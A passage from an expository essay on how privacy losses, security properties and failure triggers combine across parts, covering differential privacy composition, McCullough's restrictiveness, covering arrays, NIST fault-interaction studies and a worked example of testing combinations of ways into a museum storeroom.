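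*P*(result | *D*) ≤ e^ε × *P*(result | *D*′).

The number ε (epsilon) is the *privacy loss*. Someone who already knows every other record can change their odds about the remaining one by at most a factor of e^ε.

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever shoplifted. An app on each person's phone sends the true answer 52.5 per cent of the time and the opposite answer 47.5 per cent of the time. A shoplifter's app is then about 1.11 times as likely to send a "yes" as anyone else's. This ratio is e^0.1, so ε is 0.1. If the probability that Carol has shoplifted was 50 per cent before she answered, a "yes" raises it only to 52.5 per cent.

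If the app answers the same question ten times, randomizing independently each time, the likelihood ratios multiply. Ten answers can therefore change the odds by a factor of at most (e^0.1)^10 = e, or about 2.72. They usually change the odds by much less, because some answers contradict others.

Under the general theorem, which *Composition Basics* calls basic composition, the total loss from several releases is at most the sum of their separate losses. This holds because the randomness in each release is independent of the others once the data are fixed, so the probability of a whole series of results is the product of the separate probabilities. The factors e^ε therefore multiply, and their exponents add.

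Suppose a publisher wants to guarantee that nobody can change the odds about a record by a factor of 3. One release with a loss of 0.1 can change the odds by a factor of at most 1.11, and ten such releases, or any selection from them, by at most 2.72. An eleventh would raise the limit to just over 3, so the publisher would have to stop at ten, even though the eleventh release would be as private as each of the others.

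If both of Carol's hospitals had used this method with a loss of 1 each, anyone could have calculated a limit of e², or about 7.4, for the pair. This guarantee is not very strong, but it holds whatever the two releases contain.

The guarantee fails if the randomness is not fresh. Suppose a company publishes its total wage bill every month with a random number added. One employee leaves between May and June, and nothing else changes. If the company adds the same random number to both totals, anyone can subtract one from the other and find the employee's exact pay.

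The guarantee also covers only releases that somebody has counted. If one of the hospitals went back to k-anonymity, its release would have no known loss to add to the total.

### What the guarantee costs

This guarantee makes published results less accurate. The shoplifting survey could still estimate how common shoplifting is, because the researchers know how often the app reports a false answer and can correct for it. But if the true share were about half, the random answers would make the typical error 20 times as large, which with 10,000 people means ten percentage points instead of half a point. The researchers would need 400 times as many people to make up for this.

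A publisher trusted with the true data can do much better by adding noise only to the final statistics. For a count, such as the number of patients with diabetes, the usual method adds a random error averaging 1/ε in size. A hospital that spent a total budget of 1 on a single count would be off by about one patient on average. If it split the budget equally among ten counts, each would be off by about ten. An error of ten hardly matters for a whole country, but it would make the figure for a small village useless.

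*Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the limit on total privacy loss to a budget that a designer must divide among the parts of a system. Giving one part a larger share makes it more accurate but leaves less for the others, so the designer has to judge which parts matter most. When the budget runs out, the publisher must refuse further questions about the same data, however useful the answers would be.

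For large numbers of releases, simple addition greatly overstates the danger. Some results shift the odds towards the truth and others shift them away, so the losses partly cancel, as high and low scores do when someone adds up many measurements. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018) describes a theorem by Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan that uses this fact. If we accept a small probability δ that the limit fails, the total loss from *k* releases with a loss of ε each is at most

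ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1).

For 1,000 releases with a loss of 0.01 each, simple addition gives a total loss of 10, which would let the odds change by a factor of about 22,000. With δ set to one in a million, the theorem gives a total of about 1.76 and a factor of about 5.8. The theorem does not help with the ten releases at 0.1, where it gives about 1.77 and simple addition gives 1.

Whatever method a publisher uses, there is a limit to how accurate a large set of statistics can be without exposing people. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* describes two kinds of attack that impose this limit. *Reconstruction* attacks recover the records themselves from published statistics, and *tracing* attacks reveal whether a particular person is in the data. Tracing alone can do harm if, for example, the data come from an abortion clinic.

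### Secure systems that leak when connected

Privacy losses add under differential privacy because it measures the right thing. Computer security researchers had a similar problem in the 1980s, when they wanted to build large secure systems out of smaller ones. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), McCullough examined whether secure systems stay secure when connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, gives an example in which they do not.

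The example has secret messages, which only some users may see, and public ones. A system is *deducibility secure* if no one can use the public messages to rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

System A receives secret messages and also sends some of its own at unpredictable times. At some point it publicly outputs "stop", and then outputs whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even. This reveals nothing about the inputs, because if the output is "odd", A may have received an odd number and sent an even number, or the reverse. System B works the same way, except that it stops when it receives a "stop" message from outside. Each system alone is deducibility secure.

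When the two systems are connected, A's secret messages go to B, B's go to A, and A's "stop" also stops B. Every secret message between them adds one to both totals. If no secret messages arrive from anywhere else, the totals are equal, so the two announcements match. But if A and B exchange three secret messages and A receives one more from outside, A's total is four and B's is three, so A announces "even" and B announces "odd". Anyone who sees the announcements differ knows that at least one secret message came from outside.

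The same thing happens when someone uses a one-time pad twice. The number of messages between A and B hides the outside messages in each announcement, but it is the same in both, so it cancels out when someone compares the announcements.

Brackin and colleagues trace the failure to how B responds to a secret message followed immediately by "stop". B has no time to send another message to disguise the change in its total, so the secret message affects what it announces. Deducibility security does not forbid this, but a stronger definition called *restrictiveness* does. Treat two states of a system as equivalent if they differ only in secret information. A system is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

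- It can accept any input at any time.
- If it starts in either of two equivalent states and receives inputs that look the same to the public, it ends in equivalent states.
- Whatever it can output from one state, it can match from any equivalent state with outputs that look the same to the public, and it again ends in equivalent states.

Connecting restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system. Suppose systems A and B are connected, and A sends B a message from one of two equivalent states of the pair. By the third condition, A can send something that looks the same from the other state, and A's two resulting states are equivalent. What A sends is an input to B, so by the second condition B's resulting states are equivalent too. The pair therefore stays in equivalent states, whichever system acts. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, argues that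 this makes restrictiveness an attractive standard, since engineers can check each component once and then connect the components.

The stronger definition excludes some systems that would be harmless in use, such as B on its own. The theorem also assumes that connected systems affect each other only through the messages in the model. If two programs share a processor and one runs more slowly while the other handles secrets, the theorem does not cover what the public could learn from the delay.

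Engineers can instead keep a weaker definition and limit how they connect systems. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting systems preserves a related property, non-interference, if there is no feedback, meaning that nothing a system sends can come back to affect it. They also found a way to preserve the property when there is feedback. The example of A and B depends on feedback. If B sent its secret messages somewhere else, its total would include messages that A had not counted, and a mismatch between the announcements would no longer reveal anything.

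Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* shows that two programs can each meet a security condition that several practical tools enforce, yet be insecure when they run side by side. The condition ignores anything an observer learns from whether a program gets stuck. Suppose one program prints "1" if a secret bit is 1 and otherwise gets stuck, while another prints "0" if the bit is 0 and otherwise gets stuck. Each program can print only one value or nothing, so each meets the condition. But when they run together, exactly one of them prints, and its output reveals the secret bit.

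### Where the knowledge comes from

Tests of single parts cannot show that any of these conditions holds, because they leave out what happens when parts act together. For example, someone who started each rumour with either Anna or Ben, but never both, would never find out what Dana does when she hears the same rumour from two people.

Checking parts separately can be enough if the check measures a property with a proven rule for how it combines across parts. Privacy loss, restrictiveness, k-anonymity and deducibility security are all properties of a single part, but only the first two have a rule that supports conclusions about combinations.

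People often know enough to make a negative claim that meets this standard, even though nobody can know every way in which things might interact. For example, an engineer does not have to test every arrangement of gears, weights and magnets to say that no machine made from them will do useful work forever without a supply of energy. Energy adds up across the parts of a machine, and none of the parts creates any. Physicists and chemists learned laws like this largely by studying combinations, and the laws also apply to combinations that nobody has built.

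Even the claim that one key does not open the box assumes that the lock will work the same way tomorrow. The claim that two keys fail together also needs an assumption about how locks respond to two keys, and people can have good evidence for that assumption without being certain. The yeast experiments, for example, make it reasonable to expect that two randomly chosen genes do not interact, but they do not make it reasonable to expect that no pair among fifty genes interacts.

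The objection applies only when nobody has such knowledge, for example when someone has tried each key once and knows nothing about locks.

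## How can every combination be tested?

Someone who doesn't know a rule for how channels combine can still test the combinations. Ten channels form 1,023 non-empty sets, usually too many to test one by one, but a well-chosen test can settle many sets at once.

### Trying everything together

The most efficient trial uses every channel at once. Suppose ten people push a van together and it does not move. If a smaller group could have moved it, the ten would have moved it too, because they include that group. So one failed trial rules out all 1,023 possible groups.

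The same argument works for any monotone capability, meaning one that adding channels never destroys. If *S* is part of *C*, then *f*(*S*) cannot be greater than *f*(*C*), so *f*(*S*) must be 0 whenever *f*(*C*) is 0. For AI agents, Spera proves the equivalent result that every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe. A developer can pool the capabilities of all the agents and compute a single closure. If it contains nothing forbidden, every smaller group of those agents is also safe.

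A success is much less informative. If the van moves, the group that pushed can move it, but three of those people might have been enough. The trial doesn't show which of the other 1,022 groups could also move it.

If some channels cannot be used together, the tester has to try each of the largest composable sets. Suppose two of ten tools need the same power socket, and another two need the same clamp. There are then four largest composable sets, each with eight tools, so four failed trials rule out every composable set.

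The full-set test can give the wrong result if the channels interfere with one another. If ten passengers shout directions at once, the driver may understand none of them, even though any one passenger could have directed him home.

One test can cover every combination if it makes all the channels available without requiring the use of any. Adding channels can't reduce what is possible, because the user can ignore the extra ones. But the result depends on whether the user chooses the right channels, and a failure may only mean that they chose the wrong ones.

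She also has to find the right order and the right arrangement, as with the ladders lashed end to end. There are 9,864,100 ways to choose one or more of ten channels and put them in order, using each at most once. Trying one a minute, day and night, would take almost 19 years. A trial that uses all ten channels in one order tests only one of these sequences.

A trial can also fail by chance. If the full set works 30 per cent of the time, a single trial fails 70 per cent of the time, but nine trials all fail only about 4 per cent of the time. Nine failures are therefore good evidence against a success rate of 30 per cent, but very weak evidence against a rate of 1 per cent, because nine trials would then all fail about 91 per cent of the time.

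### The corners of the cube

Many channels vary by degree, such as the dose of a drug, so on/off trials cover only some of the possible values. Scientists who build computer models have the same problem with their models' inputs. They use *sensitivity analysis* to find out how much the output depends on each input. Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) describes changing one input at a time as the most popular method and gives a geometric argument against it.

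Suppose a model has ten inputs, each scaled to run from −1 to 1, with the modeller's best guess at 0. The possible combinations form a ten-dimensional cube with the best guess at its centre. Changing only one input moves the model from the centre straight towards one face, so all the test points lie within a sphere of radius 1 around the centre.

With two inputs, the "sphere" is a circle that fills 79 per cent of a square. With three, it fills 52 per cent of a cube. With ten, it fills only about 0.25 per cent of the cube, because its volume is π⁵/120, or about 2.55, and the cube's is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The corners of the cube, where all ten inputs have extreme values, are about 3.16 from the centre.

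Saltelli (2016) compares leaving the other 99.75 per cent unexplored to "total blindness" about what the model does when all its inputs can vary. That is too strong for models whose output is a sum of separate contributions from the inputs, because tests of one input at a time are enough to predict that output everywhere, including at the corners. But these tests cannot show whether the output is such a sum. The 0.25 per cent also overstates how much is tested, because the test points all lie on ten lines through the centre and most of the sphere is untested too. Saltelli recommends spreading the test points as evenly as possible through the whole space.

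### Every pair in six runs

Testers can also choose runs that each test many small combinations at once. A *covering array* is a list of runs in which every small group of factors takes every possible combination of settings at least once. A factor is anything the tester can vary, such as whether a channel is on or off.

Ten on/off factors have 1,024 possible settings. They form 45 pairs, and each pair has four settings (both on, both off, and one on with the other off, in either order). Six runs are enough to include all four settings of all 45 pairs. With the factors labelled A to J, the runs are:

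| Run | Factors switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) describes how to test ten factors in six runs so that every pair of factors appears in all four on/off combinations. Every factor is off in the first run, and each is on in a different three of the other five. There are exactly ten ways to choose three runs from five, one for each factor. Any two factors are both off in the first run. They are both on in at least one other run, because two groups of three runs out of five must overlap. Each is also on in some run where the other is off, because the two groups are different but equal in size.

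Six runs can cover at most ten factors in this way, so an eleventh factor requires a seventh run. *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (2011) credits the proof of this limit to Katona and to Kleitman and Spencer, who published it in 1973.

Covering larger groups takes more runs. Lawrence and colleagues give these minimum numbers for ten factors:

| Groups covered | Runs needed |
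|---|---|
| Every pair | 6 |
| Every group of three | 12 |
| Every group of four | 24 |
| Every group of five | Between 48 and 56 |
| Every group of six | Between 96 and 116 |
| All ten together | 1,024 |

The number of runs needed to cover every small group of factors grows slowly as factors are added. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that 34 on/off factors have about 17 billion possible settings, but 33 runs cover every combination of settings for any three of them. It also describes a smartphone app that has to work on 172,800 phone configurations. Testing them all at 15 minutes each would take one person about 24 years of work, while covering every pair of options takes 29 configurations, or about seven hours.

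If all six runs in the table fail to produce an effect, then no two factors produce it regardless of how the other eight are set. Two factors could still produce it when a third has a particular setting. For example, A and B are on together only in runs 2 and 3, and C is on in both. If A and B produce the effect unless C is on, none of the six runs will produce it. The condition "A on, B on, C off" involves three factors, so a tester would need the 12-run array to be sure of including it.

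For a monotone capability, a covering array is unnecessary if one can try the full set, because if the full set fails, every smaller combination fails too. Covering arrays are most useful when factors interfere with each other, because they also test cases where some factors are off.

Some runs may be impossible. The NIST manual gives an array of ten runs for testing software with various operating systems, browsers and other components, but two of the runs pair Internet Explorer with operating systems that did not support it. Deleting those runs would also remove the only test of Linux with a newer internet protocol. The tester therefore has to list the impossible combinations first, then build an array that excludes them.

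Factors with many values cause another problem, because the tester has to pick a few values to stand for the rest. The manual describes a program that fails when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. If the tester uses a volume of 200 to represent everything from 0 to 500, no run will trigger the failure, even if the array covers every pair of chosen values.

### How many factors real failures need

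Testing all combinations of a few factors at a time is enough only if the effect depends on few factors. In 1999, NIST began studying how many factors it takes to trigger a software failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier results for medical devices, a web browser and a web server. For example, one medical ventilator could fail when two factors combined, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow below 2.2 litres per minute.

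The manual adds two later studies, one of network security software and one of a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The table gives the percentage of failures in each field that took no more than a given number of factors to trigger.

| Factors | Medical devices | Browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 | Not reported |
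| 2 or fewer | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 | 53 |
| 3 or fewer | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 | 74 |
| 4 or fewer | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| 5 or fewer | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 or fewer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Between 32 and 83 per cent of the failures in the first five fields needed more than one factor, so testing one factor at a time could have missed them. Testing every pair would have found nearly all the failures in medical devices, but it could have missed almost half of those in the collision-avoidance system. No failure in any of the six fields needed more than six factors. In *Our Research Program*, Kuhn writes that the same limit holds for all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports.

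These figures may include too few failures that need many factors, because such failures occur less often and people report only the ones they notice. If every setting is equally likely, a particular setting of two on/off factors comes up in one use out of four, and a particular setting of ten comes up in one out of 1,024. The medical figures also cover only 109 of 342 recalls because the other records lacked enough detail about what triggered the failure, and those missing cases could well be the complicated ones.

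Other evidence reduces the first worry. If simple failures come to light first, failures in products already in use should depend on more factors than failures in software still in development. Kuhn and colleagues found the opposite for the medical devices. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* also cites several studies in which testing every combination of four to six factors found all the faults that exhaustive testing found. Exhaustive testing would also have revealed faults that depend on more factors, but it is possible only for fairly small systems.

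The limit of six comes from experience with software, not from a law of programming. According to the same manual, 94 per cent of 7,685 decision points in aircraft software used one or two variables, but one used 19. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know in advance how many factors will combine to cause a system's failures, so they suggest looking at the record of similar systems. If failures in a certain type of program have never involved more than four factors, testers of another such program might cover every group of five. They add that the method may work less well when failures depend on the order of events. A limit for software is also little guide to other fields, such as genetics, where researchers have found effects that involve more than twenty genes.

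The limit also assumes that nobody chose the trigger to defeat the test. The failures in the table were accidents, except those in the collision-avoidance system, where researchers planted the errors. Someone who builds a trigger deliberately can make it as large as they like. If they use Shamir's method to split a secret so that seven shares are needed to recover it, testing every group of six will reveal nothing.

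An attacker who only looks for existing faults has less freedom, because he is limited to the mistakes the programmers made. The NIST manual reports on 3,045 vulnerabilities that would let an attacker disable a system. One factor was enough to trigger 93 per cent of them, and none needed more than three.

### Finding the sets that work

When a run produces the effect, the tester still has to find out which factors mattered. Suppose that in the array of six runs, only run 2 succeeds. Fifteen settings of two factors occur in that run and in no other, and any of them could be responsible. If the capability is monotone, only settings with both factors on can explain the result, which leaves three pairs: A with F, B with E, and C with D. Three more trials would test these pairs. If all three fail, the explanation must involve at least three factors.

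A simpler method for a monotone capability starts from a set that succeeds. The tester removes one channel and tests the rest. If they still succeed, she leaves that channel out, and if they fail, she puts it back. Once she has tried removing each channel, those that remain form a minimal sufficient set. With ten channels, this takes eleven trials, one for the full set and one for each channel.

The method finds only one minimal sufficient set, and which one can depend on the order of removal, as it does in automatic searches for circuits in language models. To check for others, the tester can go back to the full set and remove each member of the set she found, restoring it before removing the next. If the capability disappears every time, every sufficient set must contain all those members, so there is no other minimal sufficient set. If the capability survives any of the removals, there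 is at least one other.

Ten channels can have as many as 252 minimal sufficient sets. This happens when any five of the ten are enough and no four are, because there are 252 ways to choose five channels from ten. There cannot be more than 252. If the ten channels are added one at a time in a random order, the channels added so far can match a minimal sufficient set at most once, because a second such set would contain the first and so would not be minimal. A given set of five has a 1 in 252 chance of being matched, and a set of any other size has a higher chance, such as 1 in 210 for a set of four. Because each order matches at most one minimal sufficient set, the chances for all of them add up to at most 1, so there are at most 252 of them. Lawrence and colleagues use the general version of this result, known as Sperner's lemma, in their survey.

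Spera claims to prove that deciding whether a given set of capabilities is a minimal unsafe one is *coNP-complete*. Computer scientists believe that no method can solve coNP-complete problems quickly in every case. But by Spera's own definition, the decision is easy. One computes the closure of the set to confirm that it is unsafe, then removes each member in turn and checks that the rest are safe. A set of ten capabilities takes eleven closures, and the paper gives a fast way to compute each one. The claim could be true only if every coNP-complete problem had a fast solution, which few computer scientists believe.

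The proof seems to go wrong at its starting point. It assumes that it is hard to decide whether a set of items includes something from every group on a list and would no longer do so if any item were removed. That can also be checked quickly, by removing each item in turn.

Finding *all* the minimal unsafe sets can take a very long time. For ten capabilities with known rules, a computer could compute the closures of all 1,024 combinations. But fifty capabilities could have about 126 trillion minimal unsafe sets, and no one could use a list that long. Many real systems probably have far fewer, but a developer may not know that beforehand.

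A developer can check whether anything forbidden is reachable by computing one closure of all fifty capabilities, however many minimal sets there are. The list of minimal sets is useful when the full set is unsafe and the developer has to decide which smaller groups to allow.

These calculations also require the developer to know the rules. A chemist who doesn't know how ten substances react cannot compute a closure and must run another experiment for each check.

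### Channels missing from the list

Even a test of all 1,024 sets covers only the channels on the list. Each channel added to the list doubles the number of sets, so the tester would have tried only half of them after one addition and an eighth after three.

However, a trial also includes any unlisted channels that happen to be present. If ten people fail to move a van on a downhill slope, the slope was helping them whether or not anyone listed it. For a monotone capability, a failed test in the place where people will use the system therefore rules out more than a failed test in a clean laboratory does, though it does not cover channels that appear later.

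Some software bugs come and go because they depend on indirect factors, such as what other programs are doing at the time, as well as on the inputs the tester chooses. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016) conclude that combinatorial testing can find such bugs with high assurance, as long as the indirect factors are present during the test. Testing every combination of inputs on an idle machine may therefore miss a bug that appears only when the machine is busy.

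The missing factor can be quite simple. Kuhn and colleagues attribute the 1996 failure of the Ariane 5 rocket to a single factor. The rocket had a higher horizontal velocity than its predecessor, Ariane 4, and the software could not convert the larger number. Tests of every combination of conditions from Ariane 4's flights would still have missed the fault, because none of those flights reached a high enough horizontal velocity.

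More testing cannot close this gap, because nobody can deliberately test a channel they haven't thought of. An argument from a bottleneck or a budget can sometimes close it, if the argument also applies to channels that nobody has listed.

### Five ways into a storeroom

Suppose a museum wants to know whether an outsider could get into its storeroom using any combination of five things: a lost staff badge, the PIN for the door, a borrowed uniform, a phone call to the guard and a ladder. It hires a tester, who may leave any item unused. The capability is therefore monotone, meaning that an extra item never makes her less able to get in. For now, we also assume that she always finds a way in if there is one.

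| Items available | Result | What the museum may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Each item alone (five trials) | All fail | No single item is enough. The 26 larger sets remain open. |
| All five | Succeeds | Some set of two or more items is enough. |
| All except the badge | Succeeds | Some successful set does not include the badge. |
| Uniform, call, ladder | Fails | No selection from these three is enough. |
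| PIN, call, ladder | Fails | No selection from these three is enough. |
| PIN, uniform, ladder | Fails | No selection from these three is enough. |
| PIN, uniform, call | Succeeds | These three are enough, and none of them can be dropped. |
| All except the PIN | Fails | Every successful set includes the PIN. |
| All except the call | Fails | Every successful set includes the call. |
| All except the uniform | Succeeds | Some successful set includes the badge but not the uniform. |
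| Badge, PIN, call | Succeeds | These three are also enough, and none of them can be dropped. |

The museum now knows the result for every set. The outsider needs the PIN, the phone call, and either the badge or the uniform, and the ladder makes no difference. Of the 32 sets, counting the empty one, six succeed. The five trials of single items were unnecessary, because the other ten are enough to determine every result.

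If the museum did not know that the capability was monotone, each trial would support a claim only about the set the tester used. For example, if she had to carry every item she was given, a guard might stop her for carrying a ladder while in uniform. The 15 trials would then leave 16 of the 31 non-empty sets unresolved.

Suppose the trial with all five items had failed. Under the original assumptions, the museum could have concluded without further trials that no selection of the five is enough. But if the tester might have missed a way in, it could conclude only that she did not get in by the methods she tried. The order in which she uses the items also matters, because phoning the guard before she arrives is not the same as phoning after he has turned her away. Five items allow 325 ordered selections, and even trying all of them would not have tested whether she could get in through a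 fire door that a cleaner sometimes props open.
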